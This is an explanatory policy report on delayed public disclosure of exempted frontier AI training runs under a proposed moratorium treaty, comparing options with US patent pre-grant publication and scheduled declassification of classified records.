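# Time-Delayed Public Disclosure of Exempted Frontier AI Training Runs

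## What is an exempted training run, and what would delayed disclosure involve?

A moratorium on AI training would forbid training runs above a set size for a period, by international agreement or national law. A training run is the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Some large runs serve purposes that even supporters of a moratorium want to allow, such as medicine or safety testing, so a moratorium would probably include exceptions. A run allowed under an exception is an exempted run. An authority has to decide which runs qualify, and developers have to give it a good deal of information to make that decision. Under delayed disclosure, the authority keeps this information confidential at first and publishes some or all of it later.

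No moratorium on training runs is in force in December 2026. In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, two members of Congress, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass. Proposals elsewhere include the appeal in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* and the British government's milder Manchester Compact. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

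### The draft agreement and its exemptions

The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), the individual multiplications and additions that the chips perform during training. The great practical advantage of this measure is that anyone who knows the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run can estimate it before training begins. But it is only a proxy for what people worry about, which is what the finished model can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

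Their paper contains the full text of a treaty, including a clause on exemptions. The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the race to superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. Under their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition of states. The two countries are the initial members of an Executive Council, and each can veto decisions of the coalition's working agency, the Coalition Technical Body (CTB). A Director-General heads the CTB.

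Under Article IV, a developer needs no permission for a training run below 10²² FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and may be monitored. The parties ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and they set a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that already existed when the agreement took effect. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Ten thousand of them would reach 10²⁴ in a little over a day. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

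Before a run in the middle band starts, the country where it takes place must report it to the CTB and include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. CTB staff read this material under supervision, with a log of who has seen what. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. Either side may refuse or demand changes, and the inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on the CTB's whitelist. They may not take data or storage devices out of the building. During training, the CTB can ask for copies of the model and order a pause if monitoring finds worrying capabilities.

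Under paragraph 4, the CTB may authorize exemptions, called "carveouts", for medical technology, self-driving cars, safety testing and anything else the Director-General considers safe, though any member of the Executive Council can veto one. A carveout can permit a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under CTB oversight, or give runs in the middle band a presumption of approval.

Paragraph 4 has no test for "safe", no duty to give reasons and no expiry date for a carveout. It is also unclear whether an exempted run above 10²⁴ FLOP still needs the inspectors' written approval. The more natural reading is that it does, because paragraph 2 covers every run above 10²² FLOP, but paragraph 4 mentions only "CTB oversight". Under Article II, the coalition presumes that any unauthorized run over the limits aims at superintelligence, and under Article XII, states may respond to such runs with sabotage or, as a last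 resort, military force. Whether a medical project is licensed or becomes a target could therefore depend on a finding by one official that neither government vetoes.

Developers would therefore have a strong incentive to fit their plans to the wording of a carveout. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that companies with an economic stake in lifting a compute limit would put substantial effort into satisfying the conditions for lifting it, whatever the intent behind those conditions. The pressure on exemptions would probably be stronger, because an exemption helps only the developer that holds it, while lifting the limit helps every developer. This pressure might lead to abusive exemptions, meaning those that an official granted as a favour, that the developer obtained by misdescribing the run, or that began honestly but were later used for work outside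 their stated purpose.

### Who would learn of an exempted run

The United States and China would learn nearly everything. Paragraph 2(f) of Article IV commits the CTB to share information about declared training runs with both countries, so that each can verify compliance for itself. Article X goes further by requiring the CTB to give them all information it receives or generates, without filtering or withholding any. Other member states get much less. Their officials may learn which tests the CTB has run on a model, and the CTB may give them a summary of the results.

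The public has no comparable right. Nothing in the draft obliges anyone to announce, at the time or later, that an exemption exists, who holds it or why the Director-General granted it. Article XIII allows but does not require the CTB to share detailed information with the public if the Director-General judges that this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction, which is a very high bar. Article XII requires any state that takes forcible action against a dangerous AI project to make a public statement "at initiation or as soon as security permits". This allows for delayed disclosure, but it sets no limit on the delay and does not apply to exemptions. The whistleblower protections would not cover someone who went to a newspaper, because they protect people who report violations to the coalition or to a member state.

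Scher and colleagues did not write a publication rule for exempted runs, but this looks more like an omission than a principle. Such a rule would fit their design fairly easily. In their commentary, they acknowledge a tension between public disclosure and confidentiality, and point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, publishes regular and detailed reports although its staff must keep industrial secrets. They also list transparency measures among the safeguards against governments misusing the powers the treaty would give them.

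### An invented example: the medical run

A made-up case helps show what such a rule would have to settle. Suppose a developer applies for a medical exemption to train a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the draft's limit and about as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's training used. The CTB grants the exemption in month 0. Training lasts from month 1 to month 4. The developer's staff start using the model in month 5, and the developer releases it publicly in month 7.

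This run does not need many chips. By the draft's figures for chip speed, a little under 400 H100s, worth roughly $12 million at the 2025 price, would finish it in three months. With 10,000 chips it would take three and a half days, so runs of this size don't always take the three months given in this example.

Different kinds of abuse happen at different points on the timeline. Granting an exemption as a favour happens at month 0. So does misdescribing a model, such as calling a general-purpose model a diagnostic one, although the evidence might appear only when someone examines the training data or tests the finished model. Misuse of an honestly obtained exemption could begin in month 5, when the developer's engineers find that their medical model is also good at writing AI code.

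### The four choices in a disclosure rule

The delay before disclosure can range from zero, which means immediate publication, to indefinite, which means permanent secrecy. Immediate publication would let outside doctors or rival firms challenge the medical run before it started. It would also show competitors the developer's plans, and it might give useful techniques to a covert project that is training AI in breach of the moratorium. Because of that second danger, Scher and colleagues would forbid member states to publish prohibited research at all. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability threefold each year, so a covert project with good enough methods could use far fewer chips. Permanent secrecy avoids both problems, but it leaves every exemption to the judgement of the people who granted it. The US patent office takes a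 middle course by publishing most applications after eighteen months, as do governments that declassify records on a schedule. A similar policy for exempted runs would have to set what to publish, when the delay starts, how long it lasts and who may read the file in the meantime.

Disclosure would naturally start with a sealed record, the full file on the run, which the developer deposits when it gets the exemption and which stays confidential until release. Under the draft, this record would hold at least the code, the data and the FLOP estimate. A useful rule would add the application and the reasons for granting it, because outsiders need these to judge whether the exemption was a favour.

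Some of this information could never be published, however long the delay. The data for a medical run, for example, may well include patients' records. For the rest, Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, offers a starting list. The paper builds on a promise that sixteen AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish how they assess the risks of their models, except where publication would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They also promised to share the more sensitive details with trusted actors such as their home governments. Belfield considers the details of a planned run individually, including its dates, FLOP, datasets, computing cluster site, expected capabilities and outside testers. Most of these have both commercial and public value, and the paper does not settle how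 to weigh the two. The case for withholding details is clearest for security, where the public might learn that a company considers its protections sufficient, while the government learns what the protections are.

Belfield divides information by who may read it. With a delay, who may read a detail can also change over time, from governments only to the public once the reason for withholding it has gone. Competitors who knew the dates of the medical run in advance could rush out a rival product, but by month 7 the product is on sale and that reason for secrecy no longer applies. The reason for withholding the site's security arrangements lasts as long as the developer trains models there, because an attacker could use them throughout that time.

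If the draft's whitelist limits an exempted run to techniques that the CTB has already approved, the run's file should contain few new algorithmic insights, meaning techniques that make training cheaper or its results better. The remaining sensitive material would mostly be data, engineering detail and business plans. How much this helps depends on whether the whitelist itself would be public, which the draft does not settle.

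**When the delay starts.** A rule that promises publication "after six months" means little until it names a starting event. With six months as an arbitrary figure, the medical run comes out like this:

| Starting event | Month of the event | Month of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Grant of the exemption | 0 | 6 |
| End of training | 4 | 10 |
| Start of internal use | 5 | 11 |
| Public release | 7 | 13 |

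The gap between the top and bottom rows is seven months, which is longer than the delay. Outsiders get the file before the model's public release only in the top row, and even then the developer's staff have been using the model for a month. The events also differ in who controls them. The authority sets the date of the grant, while the developer decides when training ends and can postpone that date by training a little more. The developer also decides whether to release the model publicly. If the model stays inside the company, where some of the more worrying uses would be, a delay that runs from release would never begin.

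Whoever sets the length of the delay has to weigh how quickly the file's contents lose their value to rivals and covert projects against how soon an outsider must learn of an abuse to be able to act on it. These two periods may be incompatible. If the secrets in the medical run stay valuable for two years, but an objection is useful only before month 5, no single delay serves both purposes, and different parts of the file would need different release dates.

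**Interim reviewers.** An interim reviewer is a person or body outside the developer who may read the sealed record before the public can. The draft already has three, since the CTB, the United States and China would all hold the file on the medical run from the start. They have the access and technical staff to catch a misdescribed run, and the two governments are rivals with good reason to distrust each other's applications. But the United States could also let a doubtful Chinese exemption pass if China did the same in return. Each would then have something to hide, so neither would gain by exposing the other. A legislature, a court or a panel of independent scientists would have no part in such a deal, but the draft gives none of them a right to see the file.

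## What happened when US patent applications began to be published after eighteen months?

Patent law offers an unusually clean test of a fixed disclosure delay because the United States switched to one on a single day. A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until twenty years after the application. In exchange, the inventor must describe the invention fully enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. Before the switch, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) kept that description confidential until it granted the patent, and it never published rejected or withdrawn applications.

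The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 (AIPA) requires the USPTO to publish most patent applications after eighteen months, whether or not it has reached a decision. The rule covers applications filed from 29 November 2000. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) puts the average wait for a patent in 2000 at about three and a half years, so the Act removed roughly two years of secrecy.

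### How the rule works

The eighteen months run from the date of the inventor's first filing for the invention anywhere in the world, which patent lawyers call the priority date. Under the Paris Convention, an international treaty, someone who files in one country has twelve months to file in others and keep the original date. If a German inventor files in Munich in January 2001 and in the United States in January 2002, the USPTO publishes the American application in July 2002, eighteen months after the first filing but only six months after receiving it.

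Publication then happens automatically unless one of a few exceptions applies. The simplest way for an applicant to avoid it is to abandon the application, which also means giving up the patent. According to *Information about the Publication Provisions of the American Inventors Protection Act* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the application stays secret if the inventor abandons it at least four weeks before publication is due.

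Applicants who want no patent abroad can also ask the USPTO not to publish the application until it grants a patent, an option Congress added to protect small inventors. Under the USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication* (2022), they must submit the request with the application and certify a definite intention not to file anywhere that publishes at eighteen months, so applicants who are still undecided do not qualify. An applicant who later files abroad has 45 days to notify the USPTO, which otherwise treats the application as abandoned.

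The government can also stop publication. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Publication of applications* exempts applications from publication at eighteen months if the invention is classified, under national security review or subject to a secrecy order, which forbids the inventor to disclose it.

Between publication and grant, rivals can read about an invention that its inventor cannot yet protect. AIPA gives inventors partial protection through provisional rights. Once the patent issues, its owner can claim a reasonable royalty from people who used the invention during that period. The user must have had notice, and the invention in the patent must be substantially the same as in the published application. The owner also has to sue within six years of the grant and pay for the lawsuit, which GAO thought might deter some inventors. For an application that took the average time in 2000,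 provisional rights would cover months 18 to 42. If the USPTO refuses the patent, the inventor gets no royalty and the description stays public.

### Why eighteen months?

The Netherlands adopted the eighteen-month period in 1964 as part of a plan to reduce its backlog of patent applications. Dutch law began to let applicants put off examination for up to seven years, and without a publication rule their inventions could have stayed secret all that time. Ron Katznelson, a critic of early publication, writes in IPWatchdog's *Pre-Grant Publication* (2016) that the Dutch apparently chose eighteen months to match the time that a search of earlier inventions and a preliminary examination then took. Nobody seems to have chosen the period by measuring how long inventions stay valuable as secrets.

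Germany followed with a law passed in 1967. Albrecht Krieger, a ministry official in Bonn, wrote in WIPO's *Industrial Property* (1968) that the dispute over it had been heated. The German patent office had nearly 280,000 applications pending and took over five years on average to deal with one. Opponents feared that there would be more unexamined documents than anyone could keep up with. Parliament cared more that companies should learn in good time about patents that might block their investments. Many German firms were already getting this information from French and Belgian patents for the same inventions, which were published sooner.

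The delay could hardly have been much shorter than eighteen months, partly because of the twelve-month priority period. With a ten-month delay, an application filed in a second country in month 12 would already be overdue for publication. Eighteen months gives that country's office about six months to process it. The priority period also explains why the delay is counted from the first filing. *System of Publication of Application*, a study by Japan's Institute of Intellectual Property, reports that Japan wanted to treat applications with and without an earlier foreign filing equally. If Japan had counted from the Japanese filing date, a foreign applicant could have had up to thirty months of secrecy, while a domestic applicant had eighteen.

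Germany regarded eighteen months as a good compromise between competitors, who wanted early warning, and applicants, who wanted time to find out whether they were likely to get a patent and to withdraw the application if not. In France, people debated whether the period was too long or too short.

The eighteen-month period has since become very hard to change. WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT)*, which governs a system for seeking patents in many countries through one application, uses the same period, and Japan has even promised Malaysia in a trade agreement to keep to it. There are a few exceptions. IIP found that Azerbaijan publishes after twelve months, and Laos and Vietnam after nineteen. A period fixed in a moratorium treaty would probably be similarly hard to change, which is a good reason not to borrow eighteen months merely because it is familiar. That period reflects filing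 deadlines and office backlogs that have nothing to do with AI.

### How many inventors chose secrecy

Before Congress passed AIPA, 26 Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate to oppose early publication. They warned that it would hurt small inventors and discourage new inventions. They argued that the burden would fall mainly on breakthroughs, which often take a long time to get from application to patent. They were probably right about which inventions the change would affect most. *Forced Out of the Closet* (Johnson and Popp, 2003) examined US patents from 1976 to 1996 and found that major inventions took longer to get through the patent office, so an eighteen-month rule would bring their publication forward most. But Johnson and Popp expected earlier publication to spread knowledge faster, and their simulation, as Hegde and colleagues summarize it, showed a small short-run benefit and no long-run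 effect.

The opt-out showed roughly how many inventors shared the laureates' fears. GAO counted about 805,000 applications in the first three years. Applicants requested secrecy for about 88,000 of them and later withdrew 8,000 of those requests, so roughly one in ten applications remained opted out. Stuart Graham, then the USPTO's chief economist, and Deepak Hegde found a rate of 7.5% for applications filed from 2001 to 2005. The patent-law blog Written Description pointed out that the more interesting figure is the share among applicants who could have chosen secrecy. About half of all applicants wanted foreign patents and so had no choice. Among the rest, about 15% chose secrecy.

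Graham and Hegde also found that small inventors who had a choice were no more likely than large companies to choose secrecy. For their most important inventions, small inventors were more likely than large companies to prefer publication. GAO reported that the USPTO had published or planned to publish 85% of applications from large organizations and 74% from small ones, but these figures also include applicants who had no choice. The gap could simply mean that small inventors file abroad less often.

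The 85% figure probably overstates enthusiasm for publication, because publication is the default and applicants have to know about the opt-out on the day they file. The blog Written Description guesses that more people would choose secrecy if the USPTO made every eligible applicant choose. But a commenter on the blog noted that small inventors presumably pay most attention to their most important applications, which are the ones they were most eager to publish. Some may also want publication because it starts the period for which they can claim royalties.

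A bigger limitation is that everyone in these figures had already decided to seek a patent, and so to make the invention public if they succeeded. In IIP's survey of 493 Japanese companies, 69% said that they fully consider whether to put an invention into a patent application or keep it as a trade secret. Inventions that stay trade secrets don't appear in the American data. The data show that people who are willing to disclose an invention mostly don't mind doing so a couple of years earlier. That is weak evidence about an AI developer that would otherwise keep its methods secret for good.

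### What earlier publication did to innovation

The laureates' prediction about the flow of inventions is easier to test. Hegde and colleagues collected 316,563 US applications filed between 1998 and 2003 that each had a "twin", an application for the same invention at the European Patent Office. The European office had published applications at eighteen months since it opened in 1977, so AIPA changed the timing for the American twin only. They measured how far knowledge spread by counting citations, the references that later patents make to earlier ones. Their estimate is the change in citations to the US patents after AIPA, minus the change in citations to the European twins over the same period. Subtracting the European change removes the effect of anything that influenced both twins equally, such as the quality of the invention or a boom in its field.

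After the American Inventors Protection Act (AIPA), US patents received 14.7% more citations in the ten years following disclosure. The average wait for a patent's first, third, fifth and seventh citations fell by 25 to 29%. Companies' citations to their own patents did not rise significantly, as one would expect if the extra citations came from outsiders learning something new.

Inventors also seem to have duplicated less work. Very similar patents overlapped less, and inventors abandoned fewer applications. In a summary of the research for CEPR, a network of economists, Hegde and his co-authors cite a separate study by Lück and colleagues, who found a drop in applications that failed because they overlapped with earlier patents.

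In the twin comparison, publishing the American version of an invention made a difference even though the European version was already public at eighteen months, both before and after AIPA. The effect was larger when Hegde and colleagues used Japanese twins, which they attribute to the difficulty of searching documents in Japanese. It was smallest for applications that had already appeared in the PCT's central collection. So information can be formally public and still reach few of the people who could use it. If an authority put the file on an exempted run in an obscure archive, or published it in only one language, it might satisfy a disclosure rule without informing many people.

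The evidence on research spending is weaker. Hegde and colleagues compared companies by how much earlier AIPA was likely to reveal their patents, given the usual waiting times in their fields. A difference of about sixteen months was associated with a 4% increase in R&D spending. This comparison does not use twins, and companies in slow fields may differ from others in ways that also affect their spending. Hegde and colleagues say only that publication "possibly" increases R&D. Still, a large fall in innovation of the kind the laureates feared would be hard to reconcile with these results, especially as US patenting rose by about 6.2%.

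Baruffaldi and Simeth (2020), in *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion*, reached a similar result on citations using a different method. They used a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just before and just after a cutoff on the assumption that they are otherwise alike. The cutoff was 29 November 2000. Applications filed from that date on were normally published after eighteen months, while earlier ones could stay secret until grant. Baruffaldi and Simeth took 160,232 patent families (groups of applications for the same invention) from the year before and the year after, fitted a trend to each year and measured the jump between the two trends at the cutoff.

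Publication came 1.13 years earlier on average. This is less than the two years usually quoted, partly because the average includes applicants who opted out. Citations rose by about 12.5%, or roughly 11% for each year of earlier publication. The 11% figure includes only citations from patents filed after the USPTO granted the cited patent, so that both groups had the same opportunity to be cited. The figure is 13% when counting from the first filing and 19% when counting from disclosure.

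Measures related to a patent's value did not jump at the cutoff, as they should have if inventors had hurried their most valuable applications in before the deadline. The result also held when Baruffaldi and Simeth narrowed the comparison to one month on either side. Citations during an application's first eighteen months, when the new rule could not yet have had any effect, did not change.

The extra citations came mostly from people who already knew the field. For each year of earlier publication, citations from the most closely related patents rose by 9%, while citations from the least related ones did not change significantly. Citations rose by 12.1% from patents handled by specialist attorney firms and by 5.7% from others. Physical distance made little difference, with increases of 8.1% from inventors in the United States and 9.8% from inventors abroad. The two studies don't entirely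 agree about neighbouring fields, because Hegde and colleagues found that distant but related patents came to overlap more. But they measured overlap rather than citations, and inventors might borrow ideas from a neighbouring field without citing many more of its patents.

Early publication also benefited patent applicants commercially. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (Hegde and Luo, 2018) studied biomedical licensing deals, in which one company pays to use another's invention. After AIPA, these deals came about ten months sooner on average. They became more likely before the patent was granted and shortly after the application was published at eighteen months, which suggests that publication caused the change. Potential buyers could now find inventions in a standard, central and credible record.

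In IIP's survey, 64 of the 493 Japanese companies (13%) said that they had suffered because competitors used inventions that publication had revealed. These were the companies' own accounts, and the expert committee behind the study did not think that Japanese industry as a whole had suffered. But particular firms could still have serious losses even if the average effect across all patents was a gain.

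### How far the comparison with exempted runs holds

Of the lessons from patents, the choice of starting event applies best to sealed records of AI training runs. When the United States kept applications secret until grant and patents lasted seventeen years from that date, some applicants deliberately prolonged the examination. Their "submarine patents" could emerge years later, after other companies had built products on the same technology. IIP credits two reforms with largely ending the practice, first counting the patent's term from filing and then publishing applications at eighteen months. A developer that could postpone the starting event for its sealed record would have a similar incentive to delay, which is a reason to count from the grant of the exemption.

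China's experience also supports setting a definite date. Its 1984 patent law let the authorities publish an application at any time within eighteen months, and applicants complained that they could not tell when to withdraw. China changed the law in 1992.

Patent applicants and exempted developers get different things in return for disclosure. Katznelson complains in IPWatchdog that the Dutch law of 1964, which other countries soon followed, made applicants give up their secrets for only "an uncertain option for an exclusive right". An exempted developer would not get even that option. It would get permission to train a model that its competitors may not train, which could be very valuable, but that permission would not let it stop others from using a technique they had read about in the published file. A patent owner can stop them, or at least claim royalties. Patent applicants also have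 a reason to describe their inventions well, since they may lose the patent if the description is vague. A developer that already holds its exemption would have good reason to put as little as possible in the file, so an authority would have to check that the file is complete before granting the exemption.

In IIP's survey, 38 companies said they request early examination so they can withdraw an unpromising application before it becomes public. This is harmless when a company gives up only a chance at a patent. In a moratorium, however, the disclosure rule would be nearly useless if a developer could train its model and then give up its exemption to keep the record sealed. Any right to withdraw would have to end when training starts.

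A deeper difference is that patent publication is meant to spread technique. Congress wanted American researchers to learn sooner what their foreign competitors were doing, and the studies count extra citations as a success. Under a moratorium, the same effect could be harmful. If the file on an exempted run explains how to train a model with fewer chips, some of the follow-on work might happen in covert projects, at least until the technique is out of date. Baruffaldi and Simeth found that specialists in the same field made the most use of early publication, and that those abroad used it as much as those at home. This is not reassuring, because a covert project's engineers fit that description much better than a journalist or a legislator does.

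This objection applies more to copying what patent offices publish than to publishing after a delay. A patent application must contain a working description of the invention, and the equivalent part of a training run's file is what an authority would most want to withhold. People looking for abusive exemptions mostly need other facts, such as who received an exemption, its stated purpose, the grounds for granting it and how much computation it covered. For the technical part, secrecy orders are a closer model than ordinary publication, but they would need narrower limits. A government that could withhold the whole file on security grounds could also hide that it had granted the exemption as a favour.

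These studies measure citations, licences, research spending and numbers of patents, not whether publication exposes abuse. Even a perfect estimate of AIPA's effects would therefore not show how many improper exemptions a similar rule might catch. The closest thing to outside scrutiny in patent law is the right of third parties to send the examiner documents that bear on an application, such as evidence that the invention is not new. The US rule, in FindLaw's *Confidential status of applications; publication of patent applications*, requires them to explain briefly why each document is relevant. Several other countries allow similar submissions.

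Companies seem to value this opportunity. When IIP asked about patents being granted before publication because of faster examination, 260 of the 493 companies (53%) said they were worried about losing the chance to object first. For an exempted run, the exemption would routinely be granted before the file was published. In the medical example, a file published eighteen months after the grant would appear eleven months after the model's release.

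## Does scheduled declassification release secrets on time?

The United States sets release dates for its classified records, but it often misses them by years when officials have to approve each release. Officials who classify a document hope the public won't read it for at least some years, as a developer does with its training methods. Patent applicants, by contrast, know when they file that the public will probably read their applications.

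### How a secret gets its release date

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets the rules for scheduled declassification. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, so a later president can replace it without Congress. The order was still in force on 3 August 2026, when *ISOO Notice 2026-04* (2026) told agencies how to apply it, and there has been no sign of a replacement since. The notice came from the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees classification across the government.

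The official who first classifies a piece of information also sets the date when it stops being secret. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025), that date can be up to 25 years away. If the official sets no date, the information loses its classification after ten years.

A general deadline backs up these individual dates for records of permanent historical value. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2010) declassifies these records on 31 December of the year they turn 25, "whether or not the records have been reviewed". A record of this kind from March 2001 should therefore be declassified at the end of 2026.

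An agency can keep information secret past its declassification deadline if it has an exemption. The information must fall into one of nine categories, including the identities of human sources and information that would help with weapons of mass destruction. The agency must apply to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel at least a year before the deadline and describe the damage that releasing each kind of information would do. Most of the panel's members come from the departments and agencies that hold the secrets. The test is stricter for keeping information secret past 50 years, and stricter again past 75, although the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction stay exempt at 50.

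In August 2026, 32 agencies and parts of agencies held approved exemptions from scheduled declassification at 25 years. Of these, 28 also had approval at 50 years and six at 75, including the CIA and the US Mint. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence was the latest to get approval, about four years before its own oldest records turn 25.

Many records contain information from more than one agency. If an Air Force file quotes a CIA report, the Air Force reviewer sends the passage to the CIA, which decides whether it can be released. The oversight office's notice restricts these requests, called referrals, to agencies that have a secrecy exemption for that kind of information, so a reviewer shouldn't consult every agency named in a file.

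### How late the records are

The best-documented delays are in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the government's collection of its important diplomatic records. By law, the State Department must publish these records within 30 years, and other agencies have 120 days to review a volume. The Department of State's *Report to Congress on The Foreign Relations of the United States* (2026) lists 46 volumes in review at the end of 2025, 25 of which had been there for five years or more. Many reviews take a decade or longer. In 2025, the department published two volumes and three chapters of another on Western Europe from 1977 to 1980. Those chapters were at least 15 years late.

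Appeals are slower still. Anyone in the United States can ask an agency to review a classified record and, if the agency refuses twice, appeal to the interagency panel. The panel decided 14 such appeals in the 2024 fiscal year, which the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) calls comparable to previous years. It closed another 44 without a ruling because they were invalid or withdrawn. It received 34 new appeals and had about 1,200 waiting. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take about fifty years.

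In one of the 14 decisions, the panel released in full documents about American involvement in Laos in 1961 that the government had withheld entirely. The release came more than sixty years after the events. Across all 14 appeals, the panel released 20 of the 33 documents in full and six in part, and kept seven secret. People presumably appeal when they think they have a good case, so these proportions don't apply to classified records in general. But they suggest that agencies withhold a fair amount of material they could safely release.

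Strong public interest doesn't necessarily speed up declassification. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which Congress created to advise the president, has been pressing for the release of a 7,000-word summary of intelligence briefings and a set of 17 interviews from the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government released the interview with President Bush and Vice President Cheney in November 2022. According to the board's *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026), interviews with five other officials, including Condoleezza Rice and George Tenet, were still awaiting release on 1 September 2026. The commission did its work in 2003 and 2004, so these files haven't yet missed the 25-year deadline. But the commission had wanted them released as fully as possible, and the board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) treats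 the delay as a symptom of wider failings.

This evidence concerns contested records, or records that somebody has to approve before release. It does not show what share of ordinary records are declassified on schedule at 25 years, and that share could be high. The Office of the Historian's *Advisory Committee on Historical Diplomatic Documentation December 9-10, 2024 Minutes* (2024) record an official telling a State Department meeting that only about 3% of cables had been exempted or referred. The wider statistics are too poor to settle the question. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026), the oversight office stopped publishing government-wide totals of classification decisions after 2017 because agencies' data were so unreliable.

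### Declassified records that nobody can read yet

A record can stop being secret years before anyone outside the government sees it. In 2010 the National Declassification Center, which the order had just created within the National Archives, faced a backlog of about 400 million pages that the archives held but had not finished preparing for release. Obama set a deadline of December 2013. After eighteen months the center had finished less than 5%, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *An Update from the National Declassification Center*. By the deadline it had worked through some 350 million pages (American Historical Association, 2014), so presidential attention evidently helped. Most of the work was processing records for public access, and only a minority of the records went back to agencies for review, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Declassification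 of the Historical Backlog*.

The center still publishes lists of records that have finished declassification. The National Archives' *NDC Release Lists* (2026) show 137 entries for the second quarter of 2026, up from 58 in the first. Each entry is a group of records, so the counts don't measure how many pages were released. Some of the material is from the 1960s. Once records are listed, a reader has to request them by collection and title, and may have to wait for a further check for private or law-enforcement information.

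Storage and funding problems also delay releases, regardless of whether the contents are dangerous. In December 2024 the State Department was still transferring its central files for 1980 to the National Archives, partly because the electronic versions had incompatible classification markings. It also could not hand over 16,000 cubic feet of paper records, because the archives had stopped accepting paper that June. Digitizing them would cost several million dollars, and Congress had provided no money for the change.

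### Why the dates slip

Agencies review records before the 25-year deadline to find information covered by their secrecy exemptions, although the rule itself doesn't require review. Traditionally, a person reads each page. State Department officials told the declassification board in 2024 that the number of diplomatic cables had made human review unsustainable. The department had started using AI to help, and had reviewed 450,000 cables this way by June of that year.

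The declassification staff is small for the job. Agencies reported the equivalent of 1,384 full-time employees whose main duty was declassification in 2024, and only 390 of them worked on automatic declassification. By comparison, officials made 49 million decisions in 2017 to classify new material based on existing secrets. More of the declassification staff, 539, worked on freedom-of-information requests, which can lead to lawsuits. The Department of State reports that other agencies give its historical volumes lower priority than these requests, despite their legal duty to review the volumes. Reviewers may also be working from old instructions. The CIA and the Navy still use declassification guides that the panel approved in December 2018, and the State Department blames outdated guidance for overly protective decisions that must then be appealed.

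Referrals would still delay releases even if reviewers read faster. The National Archives has no authority to declassify other agencies' records, so it sends them back to the agency that wrote them. That agency may send parts to several others, and each does its own review. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes the CIA overruling State Department decisions to release documents. The State Department complains that the Department of Energy and parts of the Defense Department have refused to release old information about nuclear weapons that meets the published conditions for declassification. The government's process for acknowledging covert operations effectively stopped in 2016, which stalled several volumes. A new procedure produced seven acknowledgements in 2025.

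Individual officials also have little reason to hurry. The order's text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *EO 13526* (2010), mentions sanctions for people who fail to protect classified information. The State Department's report describes years of missed 120-day limits without mentioning any consequence for the agencies that missed them. Reviewers may have to answer for releasing something harmful, but probably not for delaying the release of a harmless page. To change these incentives, the Knight Institute proposes fining the leaders of agencies that habitually classify too much and rewarding staff who successfully challenge a classification. It would also require agencies to spend an amount equal to 10% of their classification costs on declassification.

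### The case for reviewing old secrets

Defenders of review make the serious argument that some information stays dangerous for a very long time. A chemical weapon design still works after 25 years. A person who spied for the United States at 30 may still be alive at 80 in the country they betrayed, and breaking a promise to that person could discourage others from helping. When President Trump said in July 2026 that one of his appointees, Pulte, could declassify whatever he wanted, a former official quoted in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) warned that careless release could expose cyber tools, damage foreign relationships and get people killed. The official was warning about giving one person that much discretion, not about releasing old files on schedule, but reclassifying a document can't undo a death or the exposure of a cyber tool.

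Reviewers do find material that they think is still sensitive. The National Declassification Center released 92% of the first 18 million pages it reviewed, which left more than a million pages secret. The appeals panel, which releases material more readily than the agencies do, still kept seven of 33 documents closed. Outsiders can't check whether the reviewers were right about the closed pages, but it would be rash to assume that they were always wrong.

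If about 3% of cables need protection, holding all of them until someone finds that 3% delays the other 97% for no security benefit. It is better to separate the sensitive material from the rest early, while the people who wrote it still remember which is which.

### What an authority over exempted runs could copy

The most useful feature of the order is its 25-year rule, which releases a secret unless the agency acts to keep it. In the State Department's historical series, by contrast, an agency can keep a secret by doing nothing, and a legal deadline has not been enough to overcome this. A disclosure rule for exempted runs should make release the default, so that a busy or embarrassed authority can't hide a file by failing to review it. Automatic release would also have to include publication, because journalists can't use a file that is legally open but still waiting to be processed. Any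 power to extend the delay would need strict limits, or extensions could defeat the rule. David (2013), writing in *The American Archivist*, traces how this happened with declassification. The order that preceded the current one kept three existing grounds for further delay and added four more.

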